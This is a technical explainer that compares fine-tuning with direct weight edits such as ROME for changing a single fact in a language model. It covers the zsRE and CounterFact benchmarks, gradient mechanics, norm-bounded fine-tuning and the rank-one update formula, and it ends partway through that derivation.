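# Why fine-tuning can be an unreliable way to change one fact in a language model, and how direct memory edits compare

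## Facts in a language model and what an edit must achieve

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Once it has trained on enough text, it also completes statements of fact. For example, a GPT model completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". Model editing, or knowledge editing, means changing one such answer in a trained model while leaving the rest of its behaviour alone. The two main methods are fine-tuning and direct editing. Fine-tuning trains the model for a few more steps on the new fact, using gradient descent to adjust the network's weights (the numbers that training sets) so that the wanted answer becomes more probable. A direct edit treats one layer of the network as a memory and uses a formula to calculate the weight change that stores the new fact there.

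*Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* (Zhu, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) lists three reasons to edit a model: facts go stale, as when a runner breaks the marathon record; models memorise private details by accident; and training text contains biases. One could instead correct the text and retrain the model, but that would mean finding every passage that bears on the fact and paying for another full training run. Even then, the new model might get the fact wrong, because it would be only about as accurate on that fact as on others.

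Work on the problem began with gradient descent. In *Editable Neural Networks*, Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020) studied how to correct a single mistake of an image classifier or a translation system without disturbing its other outputs. They trained the network from the start so that a few gradient steps could later correct a mistake, but this takes a lot of compute if the network is a large language model that already exists. Zhu and colleagues studied how to change facts in existing models. When they fine-tuned on the changed facts alone, the models learned those facts, but their accuracy on the others dropped to almost zero. To prevent this, they used constrained fine-tuning, which bounds the norm (the size) of the weight change so that no weight can move far. Later papers use this method as a baseline and label it FT+L or FT-L. In *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*,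 De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) instead trained a second network to turn the gradient for a new fact into a weight change. In one of their examples, a model gave "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia and needed only that answer replaced with "Windhoek".

### How a model recalls a fact

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write a sentence, it picks a token, appends it and repeats. People loosely say that a model knows Pierre Curie was a physicist when it assigns a high probability to "physics" after "Pierre Curie's area of work is".

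Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token, and passes these vectors through a stack of blocks, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model on which much of the editing research began. Each block has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and adds the output of both to the vector:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

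*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) explains that attention heads carry information from one token position to another, while the MLP transforms the vector at a single position. Attention can therefore add information from "Curie" to the vector at "is", several tokens later. The MLP uses only the information already in the vector it transforms.

An MLP layer consists of two matrices with a simple non-linear function σ between them. The first matrix, the up-projection, stretches the incoming vector x to a greater length. The function σ then sets many of the entries to zero or close to it, and the second matrix, the down-projection, brings the result back to the original length:

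k = σ(W_up x), v = W_down k

These layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) studied them in a 16-layer model whose MLPs expand vectors from 1,024 numbers to 4,096. They drew 160 rows of the first matrix at random and collected the training passages that activated each row most. Graduate students found at least one pattern in the passages for every row. In the lower layers the pattern was often a shared last word, such as "substitutes", while in the upper layers it was more often a topic, such as television shows. On this reading, each row of the first matrix is a key that detects a pattern, and the second matrix holds a matching value that makes certain next words more likely. A typical input activates hundreds of these pairs in a layer, and the layer's output is their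 weighted sum.

Direct edits rest on a slightly different version of the idea, from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). In this version, the whole vector of activations k is one key, and the down-projection is a store that returns a value v for it. The key for Pierre Curie is the vector that enters the down-projection at the last token of his name. The value is the vector that comes out, from which later layers can extract "physics". (These are unrelated to the "keys" and "values" in attention.) *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an idealised picture of how a matrix can do this. Suppose one neuron is active whenever the text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, and one output feature stands for "in San Francisco". A single large weight between the two could encode the fact. Real layers spread a fact's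 encoding over many neurons, but the arithmetic is the same.

The idea that MLPs store facts is a working model, and researchers disagree about how much of factual recall it describes. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) counts the probing and editing experiments as strong evidence that MLPs are a place where models keep facts. But Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, found that the same editing methods also alter grammar, such as whether a noun after "this" or "these" is singular or plural. They concluded that MLP weights hold patterns of word use that fall short of knowledge, and called the idea that they store facts "at best, an oversimplification". Recall also differs between model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, confirmed that early MLP layers matter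 most for recall in GPT and LLaMA models, but found that early attention layers contributed more in Qwen-based models.

More recent evidence suggests that a fact is probably not stored in a single place. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested which layers must process a subject's name before the model can answer a question about it. They fed the remaining layers activations from a different subject, such as Bill Gates in place of Angela Merkel. Across 2,000 prompts per model, LLaMA 3.1 8B needed about six layers on average and Qwen3 8B about eight. In roughly four cases out of five, they also found a second set of layers that was sufficient, though it is unclear whether the models use these backups in normal operation. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) propose a more radical alternative in *Geometric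 Factual Recall in Transformers*. They trained small transformers on artificial facts and found that the subject's own vector already contained all its attributes, while the MLP only selected the one needed for the answer. They could freeze that MLP, swap in subject vectors for an entirely new set of facts, and still get correct answers. Their experiments on large models are preliminary, so it is unclear how far this finding applies to them.

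This is a reason to judge an edit by what the model does afterwards, and to be wary of claims that an edit has found the one location of a fact. Editing through the down-projection is still an option, and if a new value for "Pierre Curie" changes the answer, the edit has worked, wherever the old fact was stored.

### Three demands on an edit

Researchers who study model editing write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Pierre Curie, area of work, physics). A prompt expresses the subject and relation, and the model supplies the object. An edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object with a target answer, written o*. If o* is "medicine", the edit should make the model behave as if Pierre Curie's area of work were medicine. The example is deliberately false for testing purposes. The triple also has a direction. Meng and colleagues note that a model stores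 "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

Efficacy, the most basic requirement, means that the model should complete the prompt used for the edit, "Pierre Curie's area of work is", with "medicine". Generalisation means that it should give the same answer for other wordings, such as "Pierre Curie works in the field of". Locality, which some papers call specificity, means that everything else should stay the same. For example, the model should still associate Robert Millikan, who was also a physicist, with physics. Millikan is a neighbouring subject, which is a different subject for which the same relation had the same original answer.

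An edit can meet any one of these demands and still be useless. The table shows the answers that five imaginary models would give.

| Edited model | "Pierre Curie's area of work is" (efficacy) | "Pierre Curie works in the field of" (generalisation) | "Robert Millikan's area of work is" (locality) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edit changed nothing | physics | physics | physics |
| "Medicine" depends on Curie's name and the exact wording | medicine | physics | physics |
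| "Medicine" depends on the words "area of work is" | medicine | physics | medicine |
| "Medicine" has spread to all scientists | medicine | medicine | medicine |
| The edit succeeded | medicine | medicine | physics |

The unedited model has perfect locality. Gangadhar and Stratos (2024) point out in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* that a model that only memorises the edit has high efficacy but fails on reworded prompts and locality. A stronger push towards "medicine" usually improves the answer to the reworded prompt but worsens the answer about Millikan. Papers therefore usually combine the three scores in a harmonic mean, which is low whenever any one of them is low.

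Researchers disagree somewhat about what "stay as it was" means. De Cao and colleagues argued for comparing the edited model's predictions with the original model's, including its mistakes, because people who have tested a system before deploying it need its behaviour to stay the same. Zhu and colleagues instead measured accuracy on the unmodified facts, and both standard datasets also score locality against a correct answer.

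### zsRE and CounterFact

The older of the two datasets, zsRE ("zero-shot relation extraction"), was originally built for systems that extract facts from text by answering questions. For *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017) paid crowd workers to write question templates for relations from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and kept 1,192 templates covering 120 relations. The collection included different wordings of the same question, such as "Where did x graduate from?" and "What is x's alma mater?" Zhu and colleagues used these rewordings to test edits. For example, they would use one question to teach a model that the Della Pia Glacier is in Asia (it is in Antarctica), then test the model with a reworded question.

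In the version that later papers adopted, a zsRE record contains a question with its answer, a rewording of the question, and an unrelated question to test locality. In one record, the main question is what year the Panzer 58, a tank, entered service, and the locality question is when the Wave Hill walk-off, a strike in Australia, ended. The facts to insert are true, and an answer counts as correct only if it is the model's most probable answer.

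Meng and colleagues built CounterFact because they found earlier benchmarks too easy. The target answer in those benchmarks was often one that the model already rated as likely, so a small change to the model was enough. The targets in CounterFact's 21,919 records are therefore false answers, which start out with a low probability compared to the true ones. One record changes the location of Gazi University's headquarters from Ankara to Glasgow. The new object comes from other facts with the same relation, so a city replaces a city. Each record has two reworded prompts and up to ten prompts about neighbouring subjects, which are found with a Wikidata query. For Gazi University, these subjects are other organisations with headquarters in Ankara. Each record also has openings for free text, such as "Gazi University's headquarters is surrounded by", to test whether the new fact shows up when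 the prompt doesn't ask for it directly.

CounterFact's main scores compare two probabilities, that of the target answer o* and that of the original answer, written oᶜ:

- for efficacy and generalisation, a prompt about the edited subject counts as a success if P[o*] > P[oᶜ];
- for locality, a prompt about a neighbouring subject counts as a success if P[oᶜ] > P[o*].

In the Curie example, the edited model must give "medicine" a higher probability than "physics" for Curie and a lower one for Millikan. This standard is more lenient than zsRE's. If the model gives "medicine" a probability of 2% and "physics" 1% for Curie, the edit passes, even though some third answer may be far more probable than either. Because the test compares only two answers, even an unedited model scores between 0 and 100%. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL gives the false answer the higher probability on 22.2% of the edit prompts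 and 24.7% of the reworded ones, and it gets 78.1% of the neighbouring prompts right. A locality score of 75% after an edit therefore means almost no damage.

The choice of neighbouring subjects matters. Meng and colleagues expected an edit to do the most damage to subjects whose internal vectors are close to those of the edited subject. A change to a weight matrix acts on every vector that passes through it, so if the vectors for Curie and Millikan are similar, a change that turns the first towards "medicine" will tend to turn the second the same way. A question about an Australian strike produces quite different vectors and may be unaffected. Sinitsin and colleagues had already seen something similar in image classifiers, where correcting the classification of one picture did the most damage to the classification of other pictures of the same class. The zsRE locality score is also limited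 because unedited GPT-2 XL answers only about 24% of the unrelated questions correctly, so an edit cannot make it lose a correct answer on the rest.

The same method can score very differently on the two tests. When Meng and colleagues used plain fine-tuning on one layer of GPT-2 XL, locality fell from 24.2% to 23.2% on zsRE, which looks harmless, but from 78.1% to 40.4% on CounterFact.

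## How gradient descent writes an answer into a layer

Suppose someone wants a model to complete "Pierre Curie's area of work is" with "medicine". Fine-tuning treats this as ordinary training with a single example. The model reads the prompt, and the loss measures how far its prediction is from the target answer:

L = −log P(o* | prompt)

If "medicine" starts with a probability of 0.1%, the loss is about 6.9. The loss falls towards zero as the probability rises towards 1. A backward pass computes the gradient, which is how steeply the loss would change if each trainable weight increased. Gradient descent then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The model processes the prompt again, and these steps repeat until a stopping rule is met.

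Training settings differ between papers. Meng and colleagues trained only the down-projection of one layer, using Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step. They set the learning rate (step size) to 0.0005 and stopped at a loss of 0.03. De Cao and colleagues used a similar optimiser, RMSProp, and stopped as soon as the model's answer changed, or after 100 steps. If the target answer is several tokens long, the natural loss adds up −log P over all of them, but some code uses only the last token. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* that the FT-L baseline they tested does this. It got almost none of 1,000 edits right, so a poor FT-L score may partly reflect training on the last token alone.

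### From the output back to the weights

The backward pass starts at the output. The model computes a score y_j for each token j and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, P_j = exp(y_j) / Σ_m exp(y_m). If t is the token "medicine", the loss is

L = −y_t + log Σ_m exp(y_m)

and its derivatives are

∂L/∂y_t = P_t − 1, and ∂L/∂y_j = P_j for every other token j.

Say the model gives "physics" 30%, "the" 20% and "medicine" 0.1%. The derivatives are then +0.3, +0.2 and −0.999. A training step moves against them, so it raises the score of "medicine" a lot and lowers the others in proportion to their probabilities. The old answer, "physics", goes down only because the model gave it some probability, not because the step targets it, and often that probability is small. Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 and Llama 2 models on CounterFact prompts in *Backward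 Lens*. The models gave something other than the correct answer about 84% of the time, mostly words like "a" or "the".

Each score is the dot product of the model's final vector h at the last prompt token with an output vector e_j that belongs to token j (leaving aside a normalisation step). By the chain rule, training therefore pushes h in the direction

−∂L/∂h = (1 − P_t)(e_t − ē)

where ē is the average output vector of all the other tokens, weighted by their probabilities. In words, the push adds "medicine" and subtracts whatever the model would have said instead.

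A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens while h has at most a few thousand entries, so much of the information in the derivatives can't reach h. Godey and Artzi (2026) measured this loss on ordinary web text in five model families in *Lost in Backpropagation*. The lost part had 95–99% of the gradient's norm, and the rest pointed only loosely in the original direction, with a cosine similarity of mostly 0.1 to 0.3. The push towards the correct token still kept its sign in Llama 3.1 70B, the model they examined most closely. They studied pretraining, so it is unclear how much this distortion matters when someone edits a single fact.

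Now take a down-projection W somewhere in the middle of the model. At token position i it receives a key k_i and returns a value v_i = W k_i. Let δ_i be the error signal at that position, meaning the derivative of the loss with respect to v_i. A small change ΔW in the matrix changes each value by ΔW k_i, so it changes the loss by about Σ_i δ_iᵀ ΔW k_i. Reading off the coefficient of each weight gives the gradient:

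∂L/∂W = Σ_i δ_i k_iᵀ

Each term is an outer product, a matrix whose entry in row a and column b is the a-th entry of δ_i times the b-th entry of k_i. A plain gradient step with learning rate η subtracts η times this sum from W. For any other key k′, the layer's output then changes by

ΔW k′ = −η Σ_i (k_i · k′) δ_i

This formula explains much of how fine-tuning behaves. A step changes the layer's response to a new key in proportion to how closely that key resembles the keys in the edit prompt, measured by dot product. If the new key is at right angles to all of them, the response doesn't change.

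If we train only one down-projection, W, the keys that enter it stay fixed, because the model computes them before applying W. The total change after many steps of plain gradient descent therefore has the same form, Σ_i u_i k_iᵀ, where u_i is the accumulated push at position i. We call each term a write at position i.

An outer product has rank 1, so a prompt of n tokens produces a gradient of rank at most n. Katz and colleagues checked this with 100 CounterFact edits on GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B. In every layer but the last, the rank of the up-projection's gradient equalled the prompt length more than 98.5% of the time. In the last layer the rank was 1, as the theory predicts, because no attention comes after the last MLP, so its outputs at earlier positions can't affect the prediction.

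### Imprint and shift

Katz and colleagues call the combined effect of a gradient step on an MLP's two matrices "imprint and shift". The imprint occurs in the up-projection, where the step adds copies of the input vector x_i to the weights of some neurons and subtracts copies from others. When the same input comes back, each neuron responds more or less strongly than before, by an amount proportional to the squared length of x_i. The shift occurs in the down-projection, where the step changes the output for the same key k_i by −η‖k_i‖² δ_i (counting only the write at that position). Because a squared length is never negative, this change always moves the output against the error signal, and so towards the target answer. An edit that trains only the down-projection produces only the shift.

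The algebra leaves out normalisation layers, so Katz and colleagues also looked at real gradients. They multiplied each error signal by the tokens' output vectors to see which tokens it favoured. In one example, they edited GPT-2 medium to complete "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Paris". At layer 14, the update at the word "for" pointed towards "Paris", with "Copenhagen" close behind. The error signals at "Messi" and "for" both had a norm of 0.165, compared with 0.026 to 0.067 at the other four tokens. When they changed Eddy Cue's employer from Apple to the BBC in Llama 2 7B, they also saw the update subtract "Apple".

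The pattern was similar across GPT-2 XL. The error signals were largest at the subject's tokens in the early layers and at the last prompt token roughly a quarter to half of the way up the model. They were close to zero nearly everywhere else.

If much of the edit is a write at the last prompt token, and that write mostly adds the target token's output vector, one could skip the backward pass. Katz and colleagues ran the prompt through the model once, recorded the key k_n at the last token, and added η e_t k_nᵀ to the down-projection. They called this the "forward pass shift" and tested it on 1,000 CounterFact records. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which GPT-2 XL's most probable answer was the one the test required. It also gives perplexity on Wikipedia text, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary writing.

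| Change to GPT-2 XL | Edit prompt | Reworded prompts | Neighbouring subjects | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.4 | 11.2 | 93.6 |
| Fine-tuning, layer 0 | 96.4 | 7.5 | 10.1 | 199.8 |
| Fine-tuning, layer 35 | 100.0 | 46.1 | 5.6 | 103.4 |
| Forward pass shift, layer 35 | 99.4 | 41.6 | 6.0 | 93.7 |

(The neighbouring-subject scores are low even before any edit because this test requires the correct answer to come first in the whole vocabulary. A few very bad cases probably account for the perplexity of 199.8, since its standard deviation was almost 1,400.)

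The shift comes close to real fine-tuning of the same layer on all three tests of the fact, including the damage to neighbouring subjects. Katz and colleagues chose the layer and learning rate that gave the shift its best results. Even so, at layer 35, one write at the end of the prompt seems enough to produce most of what fine-tuning does.

### Many weight changes satisfy the same loss

The loss depends only on the prediction after the edit prompt, not on how the model responds to reworded prompts or questions about Robert Millikan. A model that answers "medicine" for every scientist can therefore have the same loss as one in which only Curie's field has changed.

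A single prompt leaves most of a layer's weight change undetermined. The down-projection in GPT-2 medium has 1,024 × 4,096 weights, about 4.2 million, but a ten-token prompt supplies only ten keys, which span at most 10 of the 4,096 dimensions. If a weight change succeeds, adding any matrix that sends those ten keys to zero leaves the loss the same, even if the added matrix changes the layer's output for other keys.

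Plain gradient descent never uses most of this freedom, because its total change is built only from the prompt's own keys. It still has to divide that change among the positions, and the loss is not a useful guide for this. The loss falls whether the layer learns to produce "medicine" after this subject, through a write at "Curie", or after this relation, through a write at "is". To first order, the write at position i lowers the loss by η‖δ_i‖²‖k_i‖², so the most effective writes are where the loss is steepest, which may not be the position that best distinguishes Curie from other people.

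All of this is derivation, but several experiments fit it. In the table above, fine-tuning layer 0 and fine-tuning layer 35 minimise the same loss and both nearly always succeed on the edit prompt, but they score 7.5% and 46.1% on reworded prompts. De Cao and colleagues saw a similar split in a BERT model that judges whether claims are true. Fine-tuning changed the chosen judgement every time, whether they trained the first layer or all layers. Training all layers instead of only the first raised the share of paraphrases that followed the change from 42% to 96%, but lowered the share of other judgements the model kept from 99% to 87%. Yang and colleagues trained 160 different parts of LLaMA-3 8B separately, each on 1,000 zsRE facts. Nearly every part could learn the edits almost perfectly, but generalisation varied a lot between parts.

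These comparisons change the layer, which alters many things at once. Meng and colleagues tested position more cleanly by using a direct edit and varying the token at which they wrote the new fact. Writing at the last token of the subject's name worked best. Earlier and later tokens gave poor generalisation, poor locality or both.

### Which other prompts an edit reaches

The dot products in the update formula show which other prompts an edit can affect. "Robert Millikan's area of work is" ends with the same words as the edit prompt about Curie. If the key at "is" mostly encodes that the name of a field comes next, it will be nearly the same for both people, and a write there will push both answers towards "medicine". If attention has already brought in much information about the person, the keys will differ more and the edit will affect Millikan's answer less. The formula alone doesn't show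 which case is closer to the truth.

The forward pass shift gives some evidence, since it writes only at this position. It cut accuracy on neighbouring subjects from 11.2% to 6.0%, while perplexity on ordinary text barely changed. So the damage seems to be concentrated on prompts that resemble the edit prompt. Katz and colleagues suggest that the cause may be activation patterns that similar prompts share, though they did not measure this directly. If the edit depends on a shared key, that would also explain why the shift works on fewer than half of the reworded prompts. "Pierre Curie works in the field of" ends in different words, so its last key is different.

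By contrast, a write at "Curie" reaches every prompt that begins "Pierre Curie". A position in a GPT-style model can't draw on later tokens, so the key at "Curie" is the same in all of these prompts. This helps with rewordings, but the write also reaches prompts about where Curie was born.

However, an identical key guarantees only an identical change in this layer's output. Later layers combine that output with the rest of the prompt, and the model was trained to give the new answer for only one wording. This might be why fine-tuning layer 0 does so badly on reworded prompts, even though early-layer updates fall mainly on the subject's tokens.

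The same rule applies to training in general. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper about models that refuse harmless requests, uses a formula by Ren and Sutherland for how one gradient step on a prompt x changes the prediction for another prompt x′:

Δ log P(· | x′) ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x)

G is the error signal at the output for the training prompt, and A accounts for probabilities having to add up to 1. K, the neural tangent kernel, measures how similarly the two prompts' scores respond to changes in the weights. If we train only one down-projection, K reduces to the dot products between the two prompts' keys, weighted by how strongly the layer's output at each position affects the scores.

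### How hard training pushes

The error signal on the target answer is P(o*) − 1. A softmax probability never quite reaches 1, so this signal never reaches zero and training has no natural endpoint. The stopping rule therefore determines how far training raises the probability. Meng and colleagues used a loss threshold of 0.03, which corresponds to a probability of e^(−0.03), or about 0.97. But an answer is certain to be the model's first choice once its probability passes 0.5, when the loss falls below 0.69. Training from that point to the 0.03 threshold raises the answer's odds from 1:1 to about 33:1, though it is already the model's first choice.

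The extra push matters because it also affects other prompts. In a simplified example, "physics" and "medicine" are the only possible answers, "physics" leads by 5 score units for both Curie and Millikan, and Millikan's prompt receives 60% of any push given to Curie's. A push of just over 5 units changes Curie's answer to "medicine". Millikan's prompt gets about 3 units, so "physics" still leads there by about 2. Raising the probability of "medicine" to 0.97 for Curie takes another 3.5 units, for a total of 8.5. Millikan's prompt then gets 5.1 units, and its answer changes too. In a real model the push doesn't pass through the later layers so neatly, but the effect should be in the same direction.

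De Cao and colleagues avoided most of this by stopping training once the answer changed, usually after a single step. Yang and colleagues argue that the more common practice of training on each edit until it fully converges "over-optimizes" it, which is one reason fine-tuning has done badly as an editing method.

### How Adam changes the picture

Everything so far assumes plain gradient descent, as in Katz and colleagues' measurements of gradients, but most editing experiments use Adam or a similar optimizer. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and divides it by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. At the first step, this ratio is +1 or −1 for every weight with a non-negligible gradient, so each of those weights moves by the full learning rate, however small its gradient.

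If one position dominates the gradient, Adam's first change is therefore −η sign(δ) sign(k)ᵀ instead of −η δ kᵀ. Plain gradient descent hardly changes the outgoing weights of a neuron that the edit prompt barely activates, but Adam moves them as far as those of the most active neurons. If text on an unrelated subject strongly activates that neuron, the layer's output for that text will then change in a way that has little to do with the edit.

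De Cao and colleagues observed this levelling with RMSProp in a question-answering model. The raw gradients were largest in the first encoder layer and the last decoder layer, but fine-tuning changed the whole model almost uniformly. They write that the adaptive learning rate "initially erases the gradient direction", and since one step was usually enough, the direction rarely affected the result. Katz and colleagues also note that Adam changes the rank of the update and the weight of each term in it, but not the error signals.

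How much harm this does in practice is less clear. For 50 edits, Katz and colleagues found the smallest learning rate that worked with each method and then measured perplexity. In GPT-2 XL's later layers, plain gradient descent, Adam and the forward pass shift damaged the model's predictions on ordinary text about equally.

### What a limit on weight movement restricts

Norm-bounded fine-tuning began as a substitute for something better. Zhu and colleagues wanted to minimise the loss on the new facts while keeping the average loss on all other facts from rising by more than a small amount δ. Checking every other fact during training would have been expensive. They reasoned that if the weights stay close to their original values, the losses should too, and replaced the condition with a simpler one:

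‖θ − θ₀‖ ≤ δ

Here θ₀ and θ stand for the weights before and after the edit. The version that worked best limits how far any single weight can move. After each step, the program moves any weight that has passed the limit back to it. Meng and colleagues allowed each weight to move by up to 0.0005 in GPT-2 XL and 0.00005 in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model.

When Zhu and colleagues changed 32 facts by training the last block of a BERT model, a well-chosen limit δ raised accuracy on the other facts from 1.1% to 43.4%, not far below the roughly 50% before the edit. Accuracy on the changed facts fell only from 82.5% to 77.8%. A very small δ prevents the edit, and a very large one has no effect.

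But limiting each weight's movement only loosely limits the change in the layer's output. If no weight may move by more than ε, no entry of the output can change by more than ε times the sum of the absolute values in the key. A key has thousands of entries, so thousands of tiny movements can add up to a large change if they have the right signs. The limit is also the same for every weight, whether or not other facts depend on that weight.

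Adam easily produces the necessary alignment of signs. In the GPT-2 XL experiments, the learning rate and the limit were both 0.0005, so the first step already moves nearly every weight as far as the limit allows. In GPT-J, the limit was a tenth of the learning rate. Once the weights reach the limit, the edit is almost purely a pattern of signs that matches the edit prompt's keys. A reworded prompt has somewhat different keys, so the signs match less well and the push is weaker. If the limit is so tight that the edit barely succeeds on its own prompt, the weaker push may not be enough.

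If this argument is right, efficacy should be high, generalisation poor and spill-over lower, which is roughly what researchers find. When De Cao and colleagues fine-tuned all layers of their question-answering model, adding a limit raised the share of other answers that stayed the same from 68% to 96%. Success on the edit itself fell from 100% to 81%, and success on machine-generated paraphrases fell from 98% to 76%. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports similar behaviour in LLaDA, a model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. When side effects were controlled for both methods, norm-bounded fine-tuning could fit the edit prompt but generalised much less well than direct editing.

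De Cao and colleagues also trained two versions of their editing network. One had to keep the weight change small, and the other had to keep the model's predictions on other inputs close to the originals. Both made about 99% of the requested changes in the fact-checking model, but the first preserved only 45% of the model's other predictions, while the second preserved 98%.

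## How a direct edit computes the new weights

A direct edit uses a formula to find the weight change that makes the layer output the target value for one key while changing its output for the usual keys as little as possible. This constrains the layer's output rather than how far each weight may move. The formula therefore requires a summary of the keys the layer usually receives.

### A matrix as a memory

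The idea is much older than language models. In 1972, Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson each described how a matrix can store pairs of vectors, a scheme known as a linear associative memory. Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, explain the simplest case. Suppose that the keys k₁, k₂, … all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The memory is a sum of outer products:

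W = Σ_i v_i k_iᵀ

Multiplying W by a stored key k_j gives Σ_i v_i (k_i · k_j). Every dot product in this sum is zero except k_j · k_j, which is 1, so the result is exactly v_j. Adding v* k*ᵀ to the matrix stores another pair and leaves the old pairs intact, as long as the new key k* is at right angles to all the old ones.

This memory can hold only as many pairs as a key has entries, which is 6,400 in GPT-2 XL. And real keys are not at right angles. If the keys for Curie and Millikan overlap, asking for Curie's value also returns some of Millikan's. Kohonen's solution was to give up exact recall and choose the matrix with the smallest total squared error:

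minimise ‖WK − V‖² = Σ_i ‖W k_i − v_i‖²

The columns of the matrix K are the keys, and the columns of V are the matching values. The weight matrix W can store more key-value pairs than a key has entries, but with small errors. The W that minimizes the total squared error satisfies the normal equation W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ.

Bau and colleagues worked out how to overwrite a single entry of such a memory. They worked with image-generating models and treated one layer as a memory in which each key is the set of features at one location in a picture. By changing an entry, they made a model that draws churches add trees growing out of the towers, and a model that draws horses add hats to the horses. They avoided retraining the whole network on a few altered pictures because, with so many weights to adjust, it quickly overfitted to those pictures and did not learn a general rule.

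Meng and colleagues adapted this method for language models and called it ROME, for Rank-One Model Editing. In an image generator, several non-linear steps follow the matrix, so Bau's team had to search for part of the update with an optimiser. The down-projection of a language model's MLP is a plain matrix, so ROME can compute the whole update with a formula.

### Choosing the key and the target value

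ROME chooses a key, chooses a target value, and then inserts the pair. In the Curie example, the key comes from one middle layer (layer 18 in GPT-2 XL), at the last token of "Pierre Curie". Meng and colleagues chose this position based on an experiment called causal tracing.

The vector at "Curie" depends somewhat on the words that come before the name. ROME therefore puts short random texts in front of it and averages the results:

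k* = (1/N) Σ_j k(x_j + s)

Here s is the subject, x_j is one of N prefixes that the model generated, and k(·) is the key at the last token of the text. In their final settings, Meng and colleagues used ten prefixes of five tokens and ten of ten tokens. Averaging over prefixes raised ROME's combined score on CounterFact slightly, from 86.1 with no prefix to 89.2, but using longer or more numerous prefixes made almost no difference.

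The next step is to find the target value v*, and ROME does this by gradient descent. The program runs the model on the edit prompt but replaces the layer's output at "Curie" with a trial vector z. It then adjusts z and leaves every weight alone. The loss is

L(z) = (1/N) Σ_j −log P_z(o* | x_j + p) + D_KL( P_z(· | p′) ‖ P(· | p′) )

P_z stands for the model's predictions with z in place, P for its original predictions, and p for the edit prompt. The first term is the loss from ordinary fine-tuning, averaged over the prefixes. The second penalizes z for changing what kind of thing the model takes the subject to be. D_KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the predictions after a second prompt, p′ ("Pierre Curie is a"), have moved from the original ones. Without the penalty, z could make "medicine" likely by causing the model to treat Curie as a hospital or a drug.

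Meng and colleagues call this kind of side effect "essence drift", and the penalty doesn't always prevent it. When they used ROME to change the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2 to Microsoft, the model generated text in one sample saying that Microsoft had used the game for years as a standard for Microsoft Office.

So the formula covers only the last of the three steps. The layer's target value for Curie comes from up to 20 steps of the Adam optimizer, which stops early if the loss reaches 0.05, when the target answer has a probability of about 95% or more. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, therefore describe direct edits as fine-tuning in two steps, and they find that the search for a target value can overfit.

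The search still adjusts only the 1,600 numbers in z, whereas fine-tuning the layer can adjust the roughly 10 million weights in GPT-2 XL's down-projection. Fine-tuning can also write "medicine" at the word "is", while the search can act only at the end of the subject's name.

### Deriving the weight change

We now have a key k* and a target value v*, and want a new matrix Ŵ that returns v* for k* exactly. Among all the matrices that do this, ROME takes the one that fits the old pairs best:

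minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk* = v*

This is a least-squares problem with an equality constraint, and the standard tool for it is a Lagrange multiplier. Each entry of v* adds one constraint, so the multiplier is a vector, Λ, of the same length as v*. The function to work with is

½‖ŴK − V‖² − Λᵀ(Ŵk* − v*)

Setting its derivative with respect to Ŵ to zero gives

Ŵ K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ + Λ k*ᵀ

ROME assumes that training has already made the original matrix W the best fit to the old pairs, so that W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ. If we subtract this equation from the previous one, the unknown values V drop out. Writing C for K Kᵀ, we get (Ŵ − W) C = Λ k*ᵀ, and therefore

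Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

The constraint determines Λ. Multiplying both sides by k* gives v* = Wk* + Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*, so

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The numerator v* − Wk* is the residual, the difference between what the layer should return for Curie and what it returns now. The denominator is a single number that scales the change so that the residual becomes zero. C⁻¹k* is the edited fact's key, adjusted for the keys that the layer usually receives, which the key covariance C summarizes. Strictly, C is a second moment, because it is computed without subtracting the mean from the keys. The change to the weights is an outer product of two vectors, so it has rank 1, which gives the method its name.

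The same formula can be derived without the strong assumption that training left W at a least-squares optimum. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) states the goal as keeping the layer's outputs for the old keys as close as possible to what they were, whether or not those outputs were optimal. This means minimising ‖ŴK − WK‖² under the same constraint.

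For any other key k′, the layer's output changes by

(Ŵ − W)k′ = (v* − Wk*) × (k*ᵀC⁻¹k′) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

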